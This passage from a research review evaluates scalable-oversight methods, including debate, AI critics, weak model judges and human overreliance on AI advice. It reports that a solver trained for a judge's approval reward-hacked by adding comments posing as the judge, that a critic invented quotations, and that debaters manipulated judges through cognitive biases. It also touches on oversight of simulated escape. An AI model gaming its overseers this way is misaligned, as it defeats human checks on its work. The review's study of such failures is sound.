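Even a modest average gain could be useful if judges knew which verdicts to trust. To test this, Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from their debate and group-discussion experiments and measured the accuracy of the more confident verdicts after a debate. Verdicts were 61.3% accurate overall, 74.0% accurate when confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% accurate when it was at least 85.

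This could help a developer decide which verdicts to send to an expert. But the strictest of these limits kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Raising the limit from 75 to 85 gained only one point. People who were less confident before the debate seemed to benefit slightly more from it, but the difference was not significant.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment with detective stories that found no meaningful link between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. These results may not apply to other debates.

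### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues reported their highest human accuracy when they combined several judges' verdicts. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When they gave more confident judges more weight, 33 groups (45.8%) were right before the debate and 47 (65.3%) afterwards.

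The advantage of weighting the votes thus rests on two of the 72 groups. The researchers also formed these groups afterwards from verdicts people gave individually, and did not run a separate trial of voting.

Voting can also make a debate's benefit look larger. Suppose individuals are right 45% of the time before a debate and 60% afterwards, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three is then right 42.5% of the time before and 64.8% afterwards. The gain is 22 points for the group and 15 for an individual, partly because voting lowered the starting score. A developer should therefore look at final accuracy, and compare the extra accuracy with the cost of paying three judges.

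Judges became more confident after discussing a debate, but not clearly more accurate. When some judges talked over a debate they had read for 3 to 10 minutes in small online groups, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their confidence also rose, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the gain in accuracy was not significant.

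### AI models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, most of these judges already knew the answers.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
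| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy also fell for the two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not significantly. For Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy significantly reduced accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and was no better than debate.

The paper's title contrasts humans, who corrected their judgments, with weaker AI models, which did not. But every AI judge in the table except Gemma finished well above the human judges' 57.6%. The AI judges had less room to improve because their training data had probably included the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

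To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false broad belief. Under these instructions, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not that of the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further toward whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose slightly from 91.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Neither change was significant. Because the instructions also told the judges to change their minds if the evidence was strong enough, some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

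More worryingly, when a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Even without that requirement, a lone judge who was right switched to the other two's answer more often than a lone judge who was wrong (25.8% against 17.7%). In panels that mixed different models and personalities, lone judges who were wrong switched more often.

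### Manipulative arguments and speaking order

The debaters in most of these experiments had no instructions to exploit human weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested what might happen if they did. Each of 369 people judged one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and judges received a bonus for choosing correctly.

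The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known human tendency. Some versions were longer than necessary, some used technical jargon, some relied on a logical fallacy, and some kept returning to the facts from the opening statements. The side whose arguments were rewritten was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would win about 59%. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any single technique.

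The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore come from techniques already selected for their promise, and ordinary wordiness or jargon may matter less. But nobody tuned the techniques to these particular judges, so a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could find more effective ones.

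Few people recognised the manipulation. After giving a verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% also named the right technique. People who identified the side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were about as accurate (52% against 51%). The manipulated side was right about half the time, so distrusting it protected judges from some false arguments but led them to reject some true ones.

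In a second result, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the first speaker and say they balanced the speaking order. But there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

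Those two stories may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the stories in which the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the others. Because judges saw each story in only one order, the effect of the order cannot be separated from the effect of the story. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time because an earlier study had found the opposite bias, in favour of the second speaker. The size and even the direction of the order effect in human judges therefore remain uncertain.

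The overall accuracy may be more important. With the two orders combined, judges were right about 52% of the time across all the debates and 51% in those without any manipulation. They did no better than guessing even though honest debaters had the same evidence as their opponents and a chance to reply. The stories were few and difficult, and the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom most readers had found suspicious.

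### Two possible answers and debaters that are not trained to win

In all of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers, exactly one of which was true, so refuting one answer proved the other. Real questions often lack this structure. If both translations of the Lojban sentence were wrong, each debater could truthfully expose the other's mistake, and the judge would still have to choose a wrong translation. A useful protocol would need to let the judge reject both answers, and these experiments do not show how well people would do that.

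Most of the AI debaters were also only instructed to argue for a side. Irving and colleagues originally proposed training debaters by rewarding them for winning. This should make them better at both finding flaws in their opponents' arguments and tricking judges, so training could improve or worsen the results. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters had not found the best strategies for deceiving judges.

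Khan and colleagues tested the effect of selecting more persuasive arguments, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *NYU Debate Training Update*, which reports preliminary experiments with an AI judge, also found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. But the same happened in baseline formats without debate's distinctive features, so the improvement may have come from better arguments in general. Neither result shows how accurate a human judge would be when facing debaters trained specifically to win that person's approval.

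### Information about one case or skill in judging

People could become more accurate after a debate because they learned a fact or because they learned how to judge. The experiments mainly support the first explanation. For example, a judge who reads the captain's order in one story can answer the question about the spaceship, but knows nothing more about the next story.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether what judges learn from a debate carries over to other questions. They had 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about the American ban on supersonic passenger flights, a judge might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

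Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, but the evidence is inconclusive. The final score was not significantly above chance, and the two questions may have differed in difficulty. They point out that the score was almost the same as when judges answered the question they had just read about. However, the uncertainty in that comparison ranged from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so a large loss would have been easy to miss.

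Even a clear success on this test would not have shown that judges had become more skilled. A judge who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can use that fact to answer the question about the accident. To show greater skill, judges would have to do better on an unrelated topic, such as nuclear fusion, without a debate to read.

Judging debates may be a skill. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 they judged between them. These judges saw the correct answer after every debate, so they could learn from their mistakes. But the researchers picked out the best judges afterwards, so some of those judges' lead may have been luck. In the detective experiment, people who reported more experience of judging debates were no more accurate than the rest.

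An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people many debates with feedback and then testing them on new topics, with and without a debate. If people improved only when they had a debate, that would mean they had learned to use the protocol, while improvement without one would mean they had learned something about judging claims. A comparison group that received the same facts and feedback without the arguments would show whether debate taught people anything more.

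## Experiments in which weaker AI models stand in for human judges

Researchers often test oversight protocols by using a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person. They give it the judge's instructions and have stronger models argue in front of it. They do this mainly because it is cheaper and faster. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used about five million model responses. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge, and analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

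Model judges also let researchers compare aids more cleanly. A person who has assessed an answer remembers it, so they cannot assess it afresh with a different aid. A model can start each session with no memory of the last one, so it can judge the same answer with no aid, with a defence and with a critique. Researchers can also show an old debate to a stronger judge, or change one line of the judge's instructions.

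Such experiments can show whether a protocol gets useful information to a judge who is weaker than the debaters. They provide less evidence about how a person would use that information, because a small model and a person may have different weaknesses.

### Debate against judging alone

Kenton and colleagues compared protocols on nine tasks. Three hid an article from the judge, five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science with nothing hidden, and one used images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models of varying strength judged them.

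Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the researchers assigned the answers to be argued for. It compared less favorably with a judge answering alone. On the hidden-article tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly. Gemma 7B did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

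The results were more encouraging when the AI chose its own answer. Judges believed a lone consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made their verdicts worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. If so, judges who cannot check arguments well should not be told to check everything.

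### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a second AI is useful. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

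The main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approved every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of 0.378. In the table, one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

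| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
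| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without the critique. The judge must also check whether the critic's objection is correct rather than just summarise it.

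One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram, with a given total size. The judge first approved a faulty program after working through the examples in the problem. The critic then pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge tried such a total, found that the program built a tree of the wrong size, and changed its verdict.

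In another problem, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for zero in the program. No such rule existed, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

It is less certain that checking caused the gains. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the five pairs cannot show which condition mattered. Another AI model classified the judges' behaviour, and no person verified its labels. In the pairs that gained, judges ended up within three points of the critic's score, as they would have if they had copied it.

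Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported more reason for doubt in *When does debate help a weak judge?* For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judges probably often rubber-stamped the critic's answers. Some of the drop must have another cause, since questions the critic gets wrong are also likely to be hard for the judge.

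The same follow-up added competition mathematics, which brought the count to five gains in eight comparisons. One of the new gains, for gpt-oss, depends on the baseline. Its judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, a one-sided defence, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate therefore avoided the harm done by consultancy but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

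A reader objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge for giving a more even mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy, which debate still raised by about 11 points in both puzzle pairs and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code.

### One critique, and a test before using it

The first critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals cut the estimated cost per puzzle for the Claude pair from $1.55 to $0.76. On code, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic brought no significant gain for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

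Debate helped less when the judge was a stronger model. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 with debate, so the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also cut the advantage to 7.3 points, so part of the original gain came from instructions that had made the judge do badly without a critic.

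Elasky and colleagues propose a test for developers to run before relying on a critic. The developer collects a small set of cases with known answers from the intended area of use, then measures how well the critic does and how well the judge does with the solution alone. The developer also reads the judge's verdicts to see whether it checked the objections. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge does not check the objections, the developer should not expect debate to help.

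The same test would work for human judges, and it would be worth reporting their accuracy separately for cases where the critic is wrong. But the test requires known answers, which are scarcest where people most need help. A critic that passes the test on easy cases may still fail on hard ones.

If the judge ends up matching a more accurate critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. The reason to keep the judge is that the critic may be dishonest, but these experiments did not test dishonest critics. Their critics could agree with a correct solution and were not told to mislead.

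### Letting the AIs settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach that leaves the judge even less to do. It used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each model defended its answer to the end, whereas in the collaborative version the models looked for the claim that caused their disagreement, and either could change sides. After at most five turns, a weak model gave the verdict.

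| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaborative discussion beat debate by 13 points, but debate was a weak baseline here. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%. The lead over separate arguments was only 5 points. Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than collaborative discussion, though a judge would have to know which model was stronger.

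The judge had almost no influence on the result. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues count this as a strength, because a weak judge does not have to settle a dispute it cannot follow. But it also means nobody catches the error when both models agree on a wrong answer. The method assumes the models are honest, and it did slightly worse than debate when the judges were somewhat stronger. It is best seen as a way for AIs to improve their answer before oversight begins.

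### Training with a critic

The models in these experiments were instructed to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when models are instead trained to win the judge's approval. Such training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn approval without doing the task well.

Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, the model in training also acted as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

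Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments posing as the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers never retrained the judge, so the solver's writing alone caused this change.

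With a critic, the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice than the small 2-point gain because a developer without correct answers cannot see when accuracy has started to fall.

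The benefit depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials without limits, critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every case because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. However, a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

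Training also overrode the critic's instructions. One version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating the solver, and late in training it rarely did so. Some of its objections exposed real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. A rebuttal from the solver helped here, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because this critic had learned to make unfounded objections.

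Kenton and colleagues also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason. It is unclear whether these differences explain the opposite results, so it is also unclear how widely the better result holds.

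### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes with the gap in ability between overseer and AI by having models of many strengths play against one another. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Each model had one rating for general ability and a separate rating for its skill in each role. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. In debates on questions designed to test truthfulness, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, but more capable debaters were not much better at winning.

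Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every step. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last AI, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The chances generally fell as the gap grew.

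The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The debaters' ratings may also not stay flat if debaters are trained to win, which Engels and colleagues did not do. In the 2026 training experiment, the unrestricted critic soon learned to beat its judge almost every time.

### From model judges to people

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both human and model judges when they could not read the story under discussion. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate made people more accurate but had mixed results for the models, most of which had known the answers beforehand. People and models may therefore respond similarly when debate gives them information from a text they cannot read, but differently when they start with different knowledge.

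A model does not get tired or bored, so it may read a long exchange more thoroughly than a person would. But a person would probably notice if a solution included text written as if it came from the judge. Model judges in these experiments also often came from the same family as the debaters, so they may share blind spots that a person lacks. The wording of the instructions can also affect model judges differently, since the simpler instructions that helped the Qwen judge made the gpt-oss judge worse.

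Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are the findings most likely to carry over to human judges, because they concern what any judge needs from a critic. They also fit the human debates that Michael and colleagues studied, in which many wrong verdicts came from judges who overlooked a clear and correct argument. The sizes of the gains are much less likely to carry over.

Results from model judges are directly useful when a developer plans to use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one. But they cannot show how an aid affects a judge's skill over time, because the model judges in these experiments did not learn from one case to the next. A person who reads hundreds of critiques may become better at finding errors or may stop looking for them.

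## Measurements of confidence and of willingness to withhold judgment

In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence sometimes rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Other researchers have studied confidence more directly or tested whether people with access to an AI will still say "I don't know".

### Three measures of overconfidence

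The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy. A judge who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. But a score near zero doesn't show that a judge knows which answers are wrong. As *Metacognition about the past and future* points out, people can look well calibrated by stating their usual success rate every time.

A second measure, discrimination, is how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calculates it as average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones. Another version, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

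The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used, reflects both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* splits it into a part for each.

Suppose a judge answers 100 multiple-choice questions, gets 60 right, and is 60% confident every time. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. An explanation could raise the judge's average confidence to 80%, while leaving accuracy at 60%, in two very different ways.

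| Judge's confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: 60% every time | 0 points | 0 points | 0.24 |
| Explanation A: 80% every time | 20 points | 0 points | 0.28 |
| Explanation B: 90% when right, 65% when wrong | 20 points | 25 points | 0.175 |

Both explanations make the judge overconfident by 20 points, but only A does harm. With B, the judge could catch every error by sending all verdicts below 75% confidence to an expert. Real judges' confidence never separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones so cleanly, but the example shows why a rise in average confidence is not enough to show that an explanation is harmful.

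### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a pattern close to explanation A. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. These ratings measure people's confidence in the AI, which matches their confidence in their own verdict only when they accept the AI's answer.

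The main comparison used long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), and statements of only how sure the AI was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

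Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the AI's wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6. With the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, it was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

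These models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Explanations also don't always raise confidence more than other aids do. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people with AI explanations were less confident than people with retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong. Average confidence in wrong judgments was still above 60%.

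An AI's confidence may also affect how confident people are in their own judgments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was removed.

### Whether people still say "I don't know"

In most of the debate experiments, judges had to choose one of two answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Some people could get advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, because relying on a good adviser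 would have been sensible.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives shares of all questions.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
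| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI's advice, people guessed more often when they would otherwise have declined to answer, but they also gave fewer right answers. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. In the third experiment, without payment, about 40% of all responses were wrong without AI and 87% with it. The effect was as strong in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as in the others, where people had to ask for it.

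Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with AI. The people with AI were right on 10% of the questions.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. People with AI also got more answers right. They declined more often in the third and fourth experiments, where they saw a reminder of the payment before every question, but not in the second, where they were told about it only at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence of this.

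Even so, most people would have earned more by declining every question. By the rates in the table, participants in the third experiment who could earn money lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the level of certainty people require before they answer. But people may have kept the same standard and believed the AI. When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, answering makes sense for anyone who is more than 50% confident, and people with AI were well above that on average. The two explanations call for different remedies, because encouraging judges to admit doubt will not help much if they feel none, but the experiments cannot distinguish between them.

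The participants received no feedback and did not know how unreliable the model was. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, in which case giving an answer would often be reasonable.

### Accepting wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People can work out the right answer to a puzzle themselves, whereas they could hardly check what a film character drives. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer about half the time and otherwise argued for the tempting one.

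The first of three experiments had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they did consult it, they accepted its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of overreliance.

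In this experiment, people's confidence averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Their accuracy across both kinds of puzzle was about 51% with the chatbot, slightly higher than without it. Because confidence rose more than accuracy, overconfidence increased from roughly 20 to 26 percentage points.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These people still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected them 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

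The experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of the two helped. Overseers rarely get such feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy without giving feedback, and their participants with AI answered 5 to 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The tasks in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison.

### When doubt does not lead to a better verdict

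Noticing a possible error helps only if the judge can correct it or pass the question to someone else. Steyvers and colleagues looked at the cases in which the AI's wording happened to match its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. People's confidence in the AI was better calibrated in these cases, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who replaced the AI's answer were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

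Experts should have more to offer when they doubt an AI. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The experts first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

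The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own rating. This does not show that the experts failed to act on their doubts. They had already rated the video independently, so if their own rating was sound, they were right to keep it when they saw a planted error. They also could not correct the AI's score itself. It is more worrying that they did not clearly object to 56% of the errors.

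False alarms would also matter more if the AI made fewer mistakes. Suppose 5% of its scores were wrong, and experts still flagged the same share of wrong scores and the same share of correct ones. Of 1,000 scores, they would flag 22 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. Whoever followed up on the objections might soon stop taking them seriously.

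### Why a high approval rate does not show overreliance

In studies without planted errors, the easiest thing to count is how often supervisors approve an AI's work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 17 expert tutors supervised an AI that helped British pupils with mathematics. The tutors could approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 messages unchanged or with only one or two characters changed.

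A high approval rate could mean that supervisors had stopped checking or that the messages were good. In this trial, many of the edits suggest that tutors were reading closely. Tutors changed the pace of the conversation in 44% of the edits, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and changed the tone in about 20%. The tutors later reviewed the edited messages and found five factual errors.

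The approval rate is almost no evidence of how many errors the tutors would catch. Suppose 99% of the messages were sound and the tutors approved 77% of those. They would approve 76.2% of all messages if they caught every faulty one, and 77.2% if they caught none. Measuring overreliance requires knowing how many faulty messages the tutors approved. The researchers planted no errors, and the review they describe covered the edited messages, so it could miss mistakes in messages the tutors left alone.

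Pupils who had help from the supervised AI solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a tutor alone, although the uncertainty range included a slightly lower rate for the AI group. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not establish that the supervision worked, because a few missed errors would barely affect the average.

### When explanations improve self-monitoring

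Some explanations make people less overconfident. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of apartments. They could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI without seeing its answer. Before starting, half of them saw charts of how the AI generally used features such as size and year of construction.

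Agents who saw the charts overestimated their own success rate by 29.3 percentage points, compared with 43.3 for agents who saw no charts. Most of the difference came from lower confidence (43.7% against 54.2%), as the agents' skill did not improve significantly. Agents who saw the charts also handed over the prediction for more apartments (54% against 41%), and the average error of the final predictions was lower, at about €184,000 against €335,000. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000.

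A second experiment asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The explanation cut average overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points and slightly improved discrimination. On difficult loans, which an earlier group had judged correctly only 46% of the time, confidence fell from 67.5% to 61.0%. On easier loans, which that group had judged correctly 81% of the time, it fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. The workers were already underconfident on the easier loans, so the explanation made their confidence on those loans less accurate.

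The conditions differed from those in which explanations had raised confidence. The participants worked in the field and had their own ideas about what mattered. Before the task began, they saw how the AI worked in general, and they never saw an argument for a particular answer. Von Zahn and colleagues found that the benefit arose mainly when the AI's method differed from the participant's own, which gave that person a reason to question it. Novices with no method of their own can't make that comparison.

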